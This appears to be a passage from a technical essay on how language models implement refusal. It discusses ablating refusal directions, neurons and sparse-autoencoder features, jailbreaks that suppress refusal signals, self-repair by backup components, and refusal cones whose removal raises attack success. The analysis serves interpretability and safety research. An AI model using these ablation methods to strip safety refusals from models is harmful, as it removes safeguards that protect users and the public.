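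An intervention meant only to control refusal can work through any route, but anyone who claims that the model ordinarily refuses through a direction needs some reason to think that hidden pathways are rare. Liu and Chen provide limited evidence that they are. In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8% of successful interventions depended on later neurons leaving their normal range. But when they trained alignments in Qwen2.5 7B that could not use the main directions of variation or the direction known to carry the signal, about 30% of the successful interventions on verb agreement depended on neurons leaving that range. Their check misses unusual combinations of ordinary values, and nobody has yet run it on refusal.

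## Components that do more than one job

An intervention that keeps a model within its normal states can still mislead researchers, because the component they change may do more than implement refusal. If a neuron helps the model refuse and also helps it apologise or do arithmetic, removing the neuron affects those other behaviours too, but a refusal score measures only the change in refusal.

### Three features in two neurons

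A neuron is polysemantic if it responds to several unrelated things. Anthropic (2023) gives the example of an image-model neuron that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars. The usual explanation is superposition, in which a network with more features than neurons can store each feature as a direction across several neurons, so each neuron helps represent several features.

Suppose two neurons represent three features: the request is harmful, the reply should be courteous, and the task is arithmetic. Each feature, when present, adds the following amounts to the two neurons' activations.

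| Feature | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Harm | 0 | 1 |
| Courtesy | 0.87 | −0.5 |
| Arithmetic | −0.87 | −0.5 |

Later layers read a feature's strength by taking the product of its direction $d$ with the state $h$ and discarding negative results:

$$\text{strength} = \max(0,\; d \cdot h)$$

The three directions are 120 degrees apart. When only one feature is present, its own strength is 1 and the products for the other two are −0.5, which count as 0, so sharing neurons causes no interference. Two features do interfere when they are present together. A harmful request that calls for a courteous reply gives the state $(0.87, 0.5)$, in which harm and courtesy each have a strength of 0.5 instead of 1. In this example, the model refuses when the strength of harm is above 0.3, and apologises while refusing when the strength of courtesy is also above 0.3.

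| Neuron set to zero | Harm | Courtesy | Reply |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 | "I'm sorry, I can't help with that." |
| Neuron 1 | 0.5 | 0 | "No." |
| Neuron 2 | 0 | 0.75 | The letter the user asked for |

Zeroing neuron 1 only makes the refusal blunt, but a keyword list that looks for "I'm sorry" would wrongly count the refusal as lost. Neuron 1 carries courtesy and nothing about harm, so a researcher who called it a refusal neuron would be mislabeling it. Zeroing neuron 2 does end the refusal, because it removes the harm feature, but neuron 2 isn't specific to refusal. On an arithmetic problem, zeroing neuron 2 cuts the strength of the arithmetic feature from 1 to 0.75, and zeroing neuron 1 cuts it from 1 to 0.25.

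A direction can also do more than one job. Hewitt (2026), in *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, trained a single steering vector that steers a model towards four different tasks when added at four different strengths. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steer well towards one task but steer towards an unrelated third task when added together. Hewitt trained the vectors to behave this way, so the results show what is possible, not how a refusal direction computed by averaging normally behaves. Still, a direction's effect at one strength may be weak evidence of its effect at another.

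### Detecting harm, deciding, wording and writing

A component whose removal lowers refusal may detect harm, determine whether the model refuses, set the wording of the refusal, or support coherent text in general. In the four-unit model, H detected harm, the gates determined whether the model refused, and G kept the text coherent, but no unit set the wording.

*LLMs Encode Harmfulness and Refusal Separately* tried to separate detection from refusal by comparing the model's states at two positions, the last token of the user's request and the last token of the whole prompt, including the template's closing markers. At each position, the team located one cluster of states for harmful requests that the model refused and another for harmless requests that it answered. They then checked which cluster the model's mistakes were closer to. Harmful requests that the model wrongly answered were closer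 to the harmful, refused cluster at the end of the request, but closer to the harmless, answered cluster at the end of the prompt. Harmless requests that it wrongly refused showed the reverse. The states therefore seem to track harmfulness at the first position and the model's behaviour at the second.

The team's own account raises a rival explanation. If the model had misclassified those requests by the end of the prompt, the states there could still be tracking harmfulness, but incorrectly. Ordinary steering can't distinguish the two explanations, because shifting the model's states on a harmless request along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction makes it refuse.

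The team designed a task in which steering the model along the two directions should produce opposite answers. After each request, they asked the model whether the request could cause harm and allowed only "Certainly" or "No" as answers. For a request about baking a cake, the model normally answers "No", which can also be the start of a refusal. Steering along the harmfulness direction should change the answer to "Certainly", while steering along the refusal direction should leave it at "No". Both predictions generally held. In Llama 2, the cosine similarity between the two directions was only about 0.1.

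This is good evidence that the harmfulness direction does something the refusal direction doesn't. It is less clear what the refusal direction does. In the team's example of a plainly dangerous request, adding the refusal direction also produced "No", in effect a denial that the request could cause harm. A component that promotes negative openers would produce that answer, but it's hard to see why a component that decides to refuse would. The task separates detecting harm from everything after it, but it doesn't separate deciding to refuse from wording the refusal.

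Some jailbreaks lowered the refusal signal but left the harmfulness signal high, so the team built a detector from the harmfulness clusters. On prompts that try to persuade Qwen2 to comply, the detector was right 75% of the time, compared with 17.8% for Llama Guard 3. *HARC*, however, describes jailbreaks as suppressing both directions, so this kind of detector may not work against every attack.

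### Components that change how a model refuses

Steering experiments also suggest that refusal directions affect how refusals are worded. When Joad and colleagues added each of their 11 directions in turn, refusals of harmful and harmless requests rose together, with nearly the same trade-off for every direction. But the style of refusal varied. Some directions produced appeals to policy, some requests for missing information, and others softer deflections.

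Khindkar and Povarova (2026), in *Refusal Register is Causally Steerable*, examined this more closely in Gemma 2 9B. They compared refusals of harmful requests with refusals to disclose the system prompt, which they call self-reference. For each kind, they fitted a direction that separates it from ordinary questions. The two directions were about 75 degrees apart, and their cosines with the usual refusal direction were 0.68 for harmful content and 0.24 for self-reference. They fitted the directions on only ten prompts of each kind, and in a space of 3,584 dimensions some direction will perfectly separate almost any two sets that small, so they rely on interventions for evidence.

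The researchers first removed the middle-layer sparse autoencoder features most active for each kind of request, and counted refusals by looking for stock phrases.

| Features removed | Harmful requests refused | Self-reference questions refused |
|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 100% |
| Harmful-content features | 55% | 100% |
| Self-reference features | 95% | 35% |

Removing random features changed nothing, and the model never refused an ordinary question. A judge model that distinguished formal refusals from deflections found a less clean separation between the two mechanisms than the table suggests. Before the self-reference features were removed, the model formally refused 65% of the self-reference questions and deflected the other 35%. Afterwards it refused 40% and deflected 50%. It still avoided answering 90% of the time, so most of the apparent loss of refusal was a change of wording.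 The harmful-content result holds up better, though the judge found that 25% of harmful requests no longer met with refusal or deflection, compared with 45% when refusals were identified by stock phrases.

Next, Khindkar and Povarova added the average difference between harmful and ordinary requests to the model's state on self-reference questions. The model still declined more than 80% of the time, but terms about danger, harm and illegality rose from 2.55 to 10.37 per 100 tokens. Adding random directions of the same size gave rates of 1.13 to 2.16. When asked for its safety guidelines, the model now declined to give "any information that could be used to harm others". Part of the rise reflects more formulaic refusals, because the word list includes stock phrases such as "I cannot provide". The experiment also used only ten questions. Adding the self-reference difference to harmful requests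 had a much smaller effect on vocabulary.

Removing harmful-content features near the end of the network changed how the model framed refusals. It often replaced "I cannot provide instructions" with impersonal warnings such as "This is a dangerous request". The features removed at that depth concerned apologies and safety warnings, whereas those removed near the start concerned step-by-step guides and other procedures. This fits the finding by Weng and colleagues that late MLP additions produce most of the tilt towards refusal words.

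Khindkar and Povarova conclude that the two kinds of refusal have separate circuits, because removal affected them differently at different depths. This doesn't rule out two detectors feeding one shared refusal mechanism, since the detectors could also form at different depths. The late edit to harmful-content features also made the model more compliant on self-reference questions, as we would expect if both kinds of refusal shared a final stage.

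A refusal direction can mostly represent wording. *Geometry of Confabulation and Refusal in Small Language Models* decomposed its direction for unanswerable factual questions into sparse autoencoder features for hedging, official language, polite phrasing and apology. Only one of these features produced the opening phrase through which the direction had its causal effect.

### Whether learned features isolate refusal

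Sparse autoencoders are supposed to help with this problem by replacing neurons that mix concepts with features that each represent a single concept. Early results were discouraging. When O'Brien and colleagues forced a refusal feature to activate in Phi-3 Mini in 2024, the model's benchmark scores fell, which led them to suggest that such features may be more entangled with general abilities than people had assumed.

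A control experiment by O'Brien and colleagues suggests another explanation. They forced on a second feature, found by the same procedure, that makes the model talk about Western philosophy. Benchmark scores fell as much or more. In one reply, the model credited Alan Turing with creating the Teenage Mutant Ninja Turtles. The damage therefore seems to come largely from holding any feature at a high value on every token, so it is weak evidence that the refusal feature normally has other jobs. O'Brien and colleagues accept that the losses aren't clearly a trade-off between safety and capability. They also note that their dictionary was small, with 24,576 features, and that a larger one might allow finer control.

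*Understanding Refusal in Language Models with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025) went further towards separating jobs. The team searched Gemma 2 2B and Llama 3.1 8B for features that mattered to refusal in each of seven categories of harm. A handful mattered in all seven, and the rest in only some. Suppressing the shared features ended refusal far more often than suppressing the category-specific ones, even within the latter's own category. The team therefore labelled the shared features "refusal" and the category-specific ones "harm".

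They then suppressed the harm features and measured how far the activity $A$ of the refusal features fell at the end of the prompt:

$$\text{suppression} = \frac{A_{\text{before}} - A_{\text{after}}}{A_{\text{before}}}$$

As a control, they suppressed random sets with 100 times as many features.

| Model | Suppression, harm features | Suppression, random features | Fall in probability of opening with "I", harm features | Same, random features |
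|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 2 2B | 0.48 | 0.05 | 0.71 | 0.06 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.51 | 0.19 | 0.37 | 0.04 |

The experiment shows a causal route from one group of features to the other, which a comparison of activity alone could not. The labels are less secure, because a feature that detects harm of any kind would appear in all seven categories and would count as a refusal feature under the team's rule. Some of the "refusal" group could therefore be general harm detectors. One test that would help is to suppress these features while the model answers a question about harm, like the one in the "Certainly" or "No" task, because suppressing a general harm detector should change the answer.

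The same study used the features to examine jailbreaks, comparing disguised harmful requests with plain versions that the model refused. When the disguise worked, activity in the refusal features was 73% lower in Gemma and 40% lower in Llama. When it failed, the differences were 18% and 10%. Activity in the harm features also fell when a disguise worked, by 49% in Gemma but only 10% in Llama, so at least in Llama the harm signal mostly remained. Suppressing the chosen features did little damage to ordinary text or reasoning, except on one set of science questions in Llama. But the team selected the features using the same requests they tested, and suppressed them by reversing their sign, which risks putting the model in an off-distribution state.

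Joad and colleagues found a comparable structure across their 11 groups, with a core of features shared by many kinds of refusal and a long tail tied to particular styles. They read the features only at the token just before the reply, which they acknowledge could miss features that respond to the request at earlier tokens.

How many refusal features a model has, and what each one does, also depends on the dictionary. In *Sparse Autoencoders Do Not Find Canonical Units of Analysis*, Leask (2025) inserted features from larger dictionaries into smaller ones. Some improved reconstruction because they added information the smaller dictionary lacked, while others could replace features already there. Leask then trained a second autoencoder on the features of the first and found that many of them were combinations of simpler ones. A "refusal" feature in one dictionary might therefore correspond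 to a harm feature plus an apology feature in another. Leask suggests choosing the dictionary size that suits the task. For a causal claim about refusal, it would be prudent to check that the conclusion holds when the ablation is repeated with a second dictionary.

### The 2026 case for single neurons

All this assumes that neurons are too mixed to study directly, which several studies in 2026 disputed. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) found that MLP neurons form as sparse a set of features as sparse autoencoders do. In October, Cammarata, of the interpretability company Goodfire, went much further in *Neural Networks Are Already Clean*. Cammarata counted a neuron's positive and negative activations separately, calling each a pole. In Qwen3 32B, about 90% of poles had one main job, around 7% had two related jobs, and 2% to 4% remained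 unexplained.

On this account, a neuron that seems to respond to an arbitrary mix of things has usually expanded from one thing to related ones. One neuron that detected the letters "iy" came to detect "diy" and then "do it yourself", which does not contain "iy". Cammarata warns that the figure depends on what counts as one job and how weak activations are treated, and describes it as a rough indication.

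Shone and Dunlap (Anthropic, 2026), in *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, looked at what neurons add to the output as well as what activates them. In at most about 1% of the cases they sampled, a neuron added two unrelated concepts at once. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, found that most neurons in another Qwen model had either a single role or one role that dominated causally, though they call some neurons "genuinely polysemantic".

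These results weaken the standard objection that neurons are polysemantic. To dismiss a claim about a refusal neuron, a critic would now need to show what else that neuron does. But a neuron can add one concept at a time and still serve unrelated purposes. Shone and Dunlap describe a neuron that adds the name "John" both when a prompt concerns John the Ripper, a password-cracking program, and when it concerns who wrote the Gospel of John. Ablating this neuron could affect both answers, even though its output is easy to describe. Similarly, a neuron whose one clear job is to add apologies might do so in both refusals and customer service letters.

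A clean neuron also isn't necessarily an important one. Shone and Dunlap found that making a model get a fact wrong usually requires changing many neurons, and refusal may be just as spread out. *LLMs are not already clean, part 1* (inneratom-ai, 2026), a reply to Cammarata, measured how many neurons each of 23 open models needs per token to keep its predictions nearly unchanged. Larger models needed a smaller share of their neurons but a larger number. The largest Gemma 3 model needed about twenty times as many as the smallest.

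The refusal direction raises a separate issue because it lies in the residual stream. Linsefors (2026), in *I don’t expect superposition in transformer MLP neurons*, argues that features need to be compressed much more in the stream than in the neurons, and expects something like superposition only in the stream. If that is right, a direction in the stream could overlap with several features even if every neuron had one job.

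Neurons with readable outputs may be useful whether or not they explain refusal. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 2*, selected neurons steered models about as well as trained methods did. The neurons also detected harmful text better than keyword search but usually less well than trained classifiers. Both results could hold even if the model does not ordinarily refuse through those neurons.

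### A test for specificity

Researchers can find out which job a component does by removing it and measuring several behaviours besides the refusal of harmful requests. Each column of the table gives the results expected if the component did only the job named at the top.

| Measurement after removal | Detects harm | Decides to refuse | Chooses wording | Supports coherent text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
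| Arithmetic, factual recall, ordinary writing | Same | Same | Same | Worse |
| Refusal of harmless requests that sound harmful | Falls if false alarms cause it | Falls | Same rate, different words | Unreadable |
| Refusal for other reasons, such as missing information | Same | Falls if the decision is shared | Same rate, different words | Unreadable |
| Answer to "Could this cause harm?" | Changes | Same | Same | Unreadable |
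| Tone of harmless replies | Same | Same | May change | Worse |

Intervening on a component with several jobs would have mixed effects. In the example, intervening on neuron 1 would alter tone and worsen arithmetic, but a judge would find no change in the refusal rate. The row on other kinds of refusal matters for safety claims because an edit that strengthens refusals of harmful requests may leave other kinds untouched or change them in unwanted ways. Questions about harm and questions about morality also need separate checks, since refusal in OLMo-3 seems to draw on only part of the model's moral information.

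The intervention needs controls matched in both size and kind. Random features are a weaker control than an equally active feature that was found by the same procedure but is linked to something other than refusal, like the philosophy feature in Phi-3 Mini. Researchers could also remove a component known to carry politeness. If the refusal score falls, the score depends on tone, and a similar fall after removing the proposed refusal component is little evidence that the component implements refusal.

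Showing that an edit changed nothing else requires enough data. If a model still refuses all 20 test questions after an edit, its true refusal rate could be as low as about 86% (a one-sided 95% bound). Khindkar and Povarova base their separation of two kinds of refusal on samples of about this size, and they report no tests of arithmetic or other unrelated skills.

A component can fail some of these checks and still implement refusal. Neuron 2 would fail the arithmetic check, even though the model in the example can't refuse a polite harmful request without it. The failure means editing neuron 2 would change more than refusal, so a developer would have to weigh those other changes first.

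## Redundant components and self-repair

Several components can contribute to refusal. If a researcher removes only one of them, the others may keep the model refusing, so testing each component separately could suggest that none of them matters.

### Parallel components, backups and retraining

Parallel components all contribute on every harmful request. For example, the two gates each add 4 to a refusal margin that starts at −2. When a researcher removes one gate, the other still adds 4, so it hasn't compensated for the loss.

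A backup contributes little until another component fails. Suppose a model has a margin of 6, to which gate A adds 8 and gate B adds nothing. If A is removed, B adds 6, so the margin falls only to 4. This is self-repair, because B's contribution changes within the same forward pass and offsets part of the loss. The ablation lowers the margin by 2, which makes A look a quarter as important as its contribution of 8. Removing B from the intact model changes nothing, so B looks irrelevant.

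| Intervention on a harmful request | Margin, parallel gates | Margin, gate A with backup B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 6 | 6 |
| Remove A | 2 | 4 |
| Remove B | 2 | 6 |
| Remove both | −2 | −2 |
| Remove A, hold B at its original value | 2 | −2 |

The last row shows how to detect repair. Holding a backup at its original value stops it from compensating, but doing the same to a parallel gate makes no difference.

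Retraining can also restore a behaviour, but it does so by changing the weights. Coalson and Hong (2026), in *Fail-Closed Alignment for Large Language Models*, removed a model's refusal direction while fine-tuning it on refusals, and the model learned to refuse without that direction. This result doesn't show that the original model had a backup. If researchers ablate a component and then fine-tune the model to restore its fluency before measuring refusal, they could wrongly conclude that the component had never been necessary.

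### Name movers in GPT-2 small

The best-documented backup components were found in a task unrelated to refusal. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) traced how GPT-2 small completes sentences such as "When Anna and Tom met, Tom handed the keys to". Some attention heads detect that "Tom" has already appeared, and others steer attention away from the repeated name. Heads called name movers then copy the remaining name, "Anna", to the output, while negative name movers make that name less likely. Backup name movers do not normally copy the name but start doing so when researchers remove the regular name movers.

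Gong, Lu and colleagues (2026) measured the effect in *Conditional Co-Ablation*. The right name's logit exceeded the other name's by 2.57. Removing the three main name movers lowered this margin by only 0.28, to 2.29, so a researcher who stopped there would credit them with about a ninth of it. The same removal raised the direct contribution of eight backup heads from 0.57 to 1.68. Removing the name movers and the backups together did 1.9 times as much damage as the sum of their individual effects.

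When Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the backups at their original outputs, the margin fell by a further 0.57. The backups' response therefore supports the answer. But their direct contribution had risen by 1.11, about twice as much, so other parts of the model probably responded as well.

### Early explanations

McGrath and colleagues named this pattern the Hydra effect in 2023. They ablated whole attention layers in a 7-billion-parameter Chinchilla model while it completed factual statements, such as which sport an athlete plays. A later attention layer often contributed more after the ablation. Late MLP layers, which normally lower the logit of the most likely token, lowered it less. When the ablated layer was in the middle of the network, these two responses together restored about 70% of the lost logit. Some researchers had suspected that models learn to compensate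 because of dropout, a training method that randomly switches off parts of a network. This model's training didn't use dropout, so dropout can't be the general explanation.

The MLP response can look like repair even though no component takes over the lost job. Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, give the example of a component that adds $x$ to a logit and a later one that responds by subtracting $0.7x$. The net contribution is $0.3x$. Removing the first component also ends the subtraction, so the logit falls by $0.3x$ instead of $x$. They call this anti-erasure. They measure self-repair as

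$$\text{self-repair} = \Delta\text{logit} - \Delta\text{DE}$$

where $\Delta\text{logit}$ is the actual change in the logit and $\Delta\text{DE}$ is the change in the ablated component's direct effect. If a head adds 0.5 to a logit and removing it lowers the logit by only 0.2, the self-repair is $-0.2 - (-0.5) = 0.3$. The formula gives $0.7x$ in the anti-erasure example, so a positive value doesn't establish that the model has a backup.

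Rushing and Nanda removed single attention heads from several models running on ordinary text. Later components usually offset only part of the loss, and the amount varied greatly from one token to the next. Sometimes they more than made up for the loss, and the model predicted better without the head.

Part of the self-repair came from normalisation. Before computing logits, a model divides the residual stream by a number proportional to its length. Removing a head usually shortens the stream, which scales up everything that remains. Suppose the right token has a logit of 10, of which the head contributes 0.5, and the rest rises by 2% when the head is removed. The new logit is $1.02 \times 9.5 = 9.69$, a fall of 0.31 instead of 0.5. Rushing and Nanda roughly estimate the average size of this effect at about 30%, but they describe it in one place as a share of the head's direct effect and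 in another as a share of the repair. For one head, zero ablation shortened the stream on every token they examined, while resample ablation did so on 91%. The choice of replacement value can therefore change how much repair a researcher measures.

They also found that the backup name movers sometimes move names on general text even when the main name movers are intact, so "backup" may describe their role in only one kind of sentence.

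### Conditional co-ablation

A backup is hard to find because it does so little in the intact model. Gong and colleagues prove that a fully inactive backup can have the same activation, gradient and ablation effect as an irrelevant component, so no score built from those measurements can always tell the two apart. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set $S$ of components already known to matter and asks whether another component $u$ has a larger effect once $S$ is gone:

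$$\text{score}(u) = \mathcal{E}\big(z_S - z_{S \cup u}\big) - \mathcal{E}\big(z_0 - z_u\big)$$

Here $z_0$ is the intact model's logits, and the subscripts on the other terms show which components the researcher has removed. $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change in the logits, with more weight on tokens that had high probability under the intact model. The same comparison works for the refusal margins in the table. Removing backup B has an effect of 0 while A is present and 6 once A is gone, so B gets a positive score. Removing a parallel gate has an effect of 4 in both cases, so its score is 0.

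A component can have a positive score even if it was already active. In the four-unit model, where either gate is enough for refusal, B is on for every harmful request, but removing it affects refusal only after A is gone. The score reflects how B's importance depends on A. To find out whether B's value also changed in response to A's removal, one would still need to hold B at its original value.

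Gong and colleagues tested whether the score could pick out the eight known backups among 141 heads in GPT-2 small. Its AUROC was 0.941, compared with 0.665 for the best score computed from the intact model alone. They also searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that matched the real name movers in depth, damage to the task and total change in the output. Removing each of the 16 best-matched sets instead of the name movers gave an average AUROC of 0.40, below chance. So a disturbance of similar size isn't enough for the method to find these backups. Keeping the normalisation fixed raised the AUROC to 0.983, so rescaling doesn't explain the result.

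A simpler measure, the change in each head's direct contribution to the right name, did even better, at 0.971. But it closely resembles the method researchers first used to identify these backups, so it had an advantage on this test. It also requires knowing in advance which output matters.

The evidence beyond this circuit is weaker. Gong and colleagues compared their score with the amount of repair each head provided in 12 other experiments, covering four mechanisms. The rank correlation was positive in 11 experiments but averaged only 0.12. The method is better supported as a way to find candidates for further testing than as a measure of how much repair each head provides.

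### Apparent repair as a standing counterweight

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026) argue in *Every Ablation Is a Dose* that apparent repair is usually a component behaving as it always does. Their explanation, which generalises anti-erasure, is that a later component opposes a signal in proportion to the signal's strength, so weakening the signal also weakens the opposition.

To test this, they varied the strength of a signal instead of deleting it. They gave four chat models pairs of statements, one true and one false, that were otherwise identical, and asked for a verdict. In each model, one or two neurons carried slightly more than half of the total effect on the verdict. If such a neuron has activation $a(x)$ on one statement and $a(x')$ on its partner, the dose of a replacement value $v$ is

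$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta}, \qquad m = \frac{a(x) + a(x')}{2}, \qquad \Delta = a(x') - a(x)$$

A dose of 1 leaves the neuron unchanged, 0 removes the difference between the two statements, and −1 gives the neuron the value it has on the other statement. The same scale could apply to refusal. Suppose a neuron has an activation of 6 on a harmful request and 2 on the matched harmless one, so the average is $m = 4$ and the difference is $\Delta = -4$. Setting the neuron to 4 is a dose of 0, and setting it to zero is a dose of −2, well past the harmless value. An ordinary ablation therefore tests a single dose that the researcher didn't choose and that varies between pairs of prompts.

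Ahmad and colleagues then measured how much each later component $r$ contributed to the right verdict at several doses. They found that the contribution followed an affine law between −1 and 1:

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda$$

The slope $\gamma_r$ shows how a component responds to the signal. A component with a negative slope is called a counterweight, and one with a positive slope is called a relay. Of 81 later components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of those were counterweights. Lines fitted at three doses predicted the results at two intermediate doses fairly well, with an $R^2$ (the share of variation explained) of 0.65 to 0.91 depending on the model. Slopes also tended to be steeper when the component's input weights were better aligned with what the core neuron writes, which suggests that the coupling exists before anyone intervenes.

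They repeated the experiment on the name-mover circuit. Of the ten later heads that their intervention could affect, seven followed the law, all with negative slopes. These included five backups and one negative name mover, whose slope was seven times as steep as any other. Two more backups barely responded. The last head, another negative name mover, had a curved response, but it became a straight line when they controlled the head that passed it most of the signal.

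### What would separate the two accounts

Suppose an ablation corresponds to a dose of 0. A counterweight and a backup that switches on at a threshold could then respond by the same amount:

| Dose | Contribution of a counterweight | Contribution of a threshold backup |
|---|---|---|
| 1 (intact) | −1 | 0 |
| 0.5 | −0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 0.5 | 1.5 |
| −0.5 | 1.25 | 1.5 |
| −1 | 2 | 1.5 |

In both cases, the contribution rises by 1.5 between the intact model and the ablation. The cases differ at 0.5, where the counterweight has moved halfway but the backup hasn't moved. Holding the component at its original value wouldn't distinguish them. It would stop the backup from compensating and keep the counterweight's opposition in place, so the margin would fall either way.

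The most direct test would vary the signal in small steps between 1 and 0. Ahmad and colleagues have only one dose between those values, and they acknowledge that their held-out doses show a smooth response but don't rule out other smooth curves. A negative slope alone also doesn't mean that a component opposes the signal in the intact model. With $\text{own}_r = 1$ and $\gamma_r = -1$, a component contributes 0 when the model is intact, 1 at a dose of 0 and 2 at a dose of −1. Most people would call that component a backup, even though its response is linear.

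The evidence from the name task seems to favour a mixture. The steepest head is clearly a counterweight, but the eight backups together already supported the right name by 0.57 in the intact model, so as a group they were neither silent nor opposed to it. Their response also grew as Gong and colleagues removed one, two and then three name movers. This fits a gradual response better than one shared threshold, though backups with different thresholds could produce the same pattern.

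The distinction would matter for safety. If removing a refusal component only stops another component from counteracting it, the model may have no second way to refuse. If the removal activates a backup, the model has a second way to refuse, and an attack on the first component alone might fail. Neither Gong and colleagues nor Ahmad and colleagues tested refusal.

### Three rounds of ablation in vision-language models

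Some evidence suggests redundancy in refusal. Prakash and colleagues reported that some refusal-related features in two open models stay inactive until someone suppresses earlier ones. Li and colleagues looked for backups more systematically in ten vision-language models with 2 to 32 billion parameters.

They searched for refusal neurons in three rounds. After each round, they held the confirmed neurons at their average activation on safe requests and ran the whole search again, with a newly trained probe and new control neurons. The three rounds found 48 to 130 neurons per model, about 0.01% of the total. The first round alone found between 38% and 78% of them.

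They then ablated all the confirmed neurons together. The table gives the fall in refusal, in percentage points, on held-out requests from the sources used in the search and on requests from a different benchmark, Do-Not-Answer. The last column, from a separate set of 472 harmful requests, is the fall in refusal measured by a judge model divided by the fall measured by a keyword list.

| Model | Neurons found in rounds 1, 2 and 3 | Fall, same sources | Fall, new benchmark | Judge-to-keyword ratio |
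|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-VL-7B | 76, 22, 7 | 21 | 16.5 | 0.85 |
| Qwen3-VL-2B | 34, 10, 4 | 33 | 21 | 1.12 |
| Qwen3-VL-8B | 55, 26, 11 | 15.5 | 7.5 | 0.46 |
| Qwen3-VL-32B | 50, 10, 13 | 14.5 | 4.5 | 0.37 |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 67, 30, 3 | 9 | 7.5 | 0.09 |
| Qwen3.5-9B-Thinking | 50, 55, 25 | 9 | 7.5 | 0.13 |
| InternVL3.5-8B | 60, 11, 11 | 21 | 15 | 0.58 |
| InternVL3.5-14B | 43, 21, 13 | 18.5 | 11.5 | 0.66 |
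| Gemma-4-31B | 64, 29, 30 | 17.5 | 2 | 0.97 |
| GLM-4.1V-9B-Thinking | 40, 1, 10 | 29.5 | 8 | 1.88 |

Refusal fell in every model, by 9 to 33 points on the familiar sources and by 2 to 21 points on the new benchmark. Much of it therefore remained. General ability changed little, with accuracy on exam questions changing by at most 0.3 points in the seven models tested.

On a third set of harmful requests, shown with various images or none, refusal rates fell by 8 to 87 percentage points. Qwen3-VL-2B went from refusing 93% of these requests to 6%, while Qwen3.5-9B still refused 90%. Li and colleagues had kept only requests that at least eight of the ten models refused in plain text, so refusal rates had further to fall. The neurons therefore account for nearly all refusal in some models on some requests, but for little of it in other cases.

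The ratios show that part of the effect was a change in wording. Qwen3.5-9B had a ratio of 0.09, meaning that the fall in refusals measured by the judge was less than a tenth of the fall measured by the keyword list, so the model mostly dropped its stock phrases and kept refusing. Li and colleagues say that eight of the ten models show an effect on the decision to refuse, but they count a model with a ratio of 0.37, which seems generous. The ratio also depends on the requests. Gemma's was 0.97 on the 472 requests and 0.09 on Do-Not-Answer.

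The same search, run on harmful images paired with a neutral question, found 0 to 9 neurons per model. Ablating them had no consistent effect on new images, but ablating the text neurons lowered refusal of harmful images by 20 points on average. These models therefore seem to handle much of the harm in images through the neurons they use for text.

Li and colleagues also projected out directions that separate harmful from harmless inputs. In Qwen2.5-VL, removing five text directions at one layer lowered the keyword refusal rate by 5 points, and removing 50 lowered it by 6. They conclude that text safety is concentrated in about five directions. But most refusal remained when the effect levelled off, so this experiment provides little evidence about what supports the rest.

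### Do later rounds prove repair?

Li and colleagues describe the neurons from later rounds as backups that stronger neurons had masked. The later rounds show that the first search missed some neurons, but there are at least two other explanations for why.

Some neurons confirmed in round two may not have been tested in round one. The probe shortlisted 1,800 to 2,300 candidates per model, and Li and colleagues tested at most 500 in each round. Confirmed neurons then left the pool, which made room for untested ones. Round two also used a new probe, which changed the ranking, and new control neurons, which changed the threshold for confirmation. A neuron could pass in round two for any of these reasons without changing its behaviour.

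The other is that the neurons may work in parallel. Li and colleagues scored each neuron by how much it changed the probability of opening with a refusal, rather than by how much it changed the margin. In the example with two parallel gates, removing the first lowers the probability of refusal by only 0.12, and removing the second as well lowers it by another 0.76. The second gate looks six times as important once the first is gone, although it adds 4 to the margin in both cases. A weak parallel neuron could fail the test in round one and pass in round two for the same reason.

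To show repair, Li and colleagues would need to measure the later neurons in the intact model and again after removing the earlier ones, using the same test and a score based on logits. They would also need to show that holding the later neurons at their original activations after the removal reduces refusal further. Without these checks, the study is good evidence that refusal involves more neurons than one round can find, but not that the extra neurons compensate for the removed ones.

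The failed ablations in GPT-OSS-20B and the edits to different sets of rows that each increased refusal also do not establish that those models have backup components.

### Refusal cones and independent directions

Wollschläger, Elstner and colleagues (2025), in *The Geometry of Refusal in Large Language Models*, trained directions instead of computing them from averages. They optimised each direction for the same kinds of adding and removing tests that Arditi and colleagues had used to choose theirs. On average, removing these directions reduced accuracy on TruthfulQA about 40% less than removing the usual refusal direction did.

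They then searched for whole regions of such directions. A refusal cone contains every combination

$$r = c_1 b_1 + c_2 b_2 + \dots + c_N b_N, \qquad c_i \geq 0$$

where the vectors $b_i$ are at right angles to one another and at least one $c_i$ is above zero. Wollschläger and colleagues found cones with up to five dimensions in all the models they tested, and they checked each cone by removing 256 directions sampled from it. In the smaller models, more of the sampled directions failed as the number of dimensions grew. Even a two-dimensional cone contains infinitely many directions that control refusal.

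Perpendicular directions can still affect each other. Suppose a state has the coordinates $(5, 3)$, and a later layer adds half of the first coordinate to the second, giving $(5, 5.5)$. If a researcher sets the first coordinate to zero before that layer, the result is $(0, 3)$, so removing the first direction has also weakened the second. Wollschläger and colleagues saw this in Gemma 2 2B, where removing either of two perpendicular refusal directions reduced the other's presence in later layers.

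They therefore propose a stricter condition, representational independence. Two directions $r$ and $v$ satisfy it if, at every layer examined,

$$\cos(x, r) = \cos(x_{-v},\, r) \quad \text{and} \quad \cos(x, v) = \cos(x_{-r},\, v)$$

where $x$ is the normal state at that layer and $x_{-v}$ is the state when $v$ has been ablated. In other words, removing one direction doesn't change how strongly the other appears. They found several directions that came close to this condition and still affected refusal much more than random directions did, though each new one tended to have a weaker effect than the last. In Gemma 2 2B, removing more of them together raised attack success steadily, and removing four or more had a larger effect than removing the usual refusal direction.

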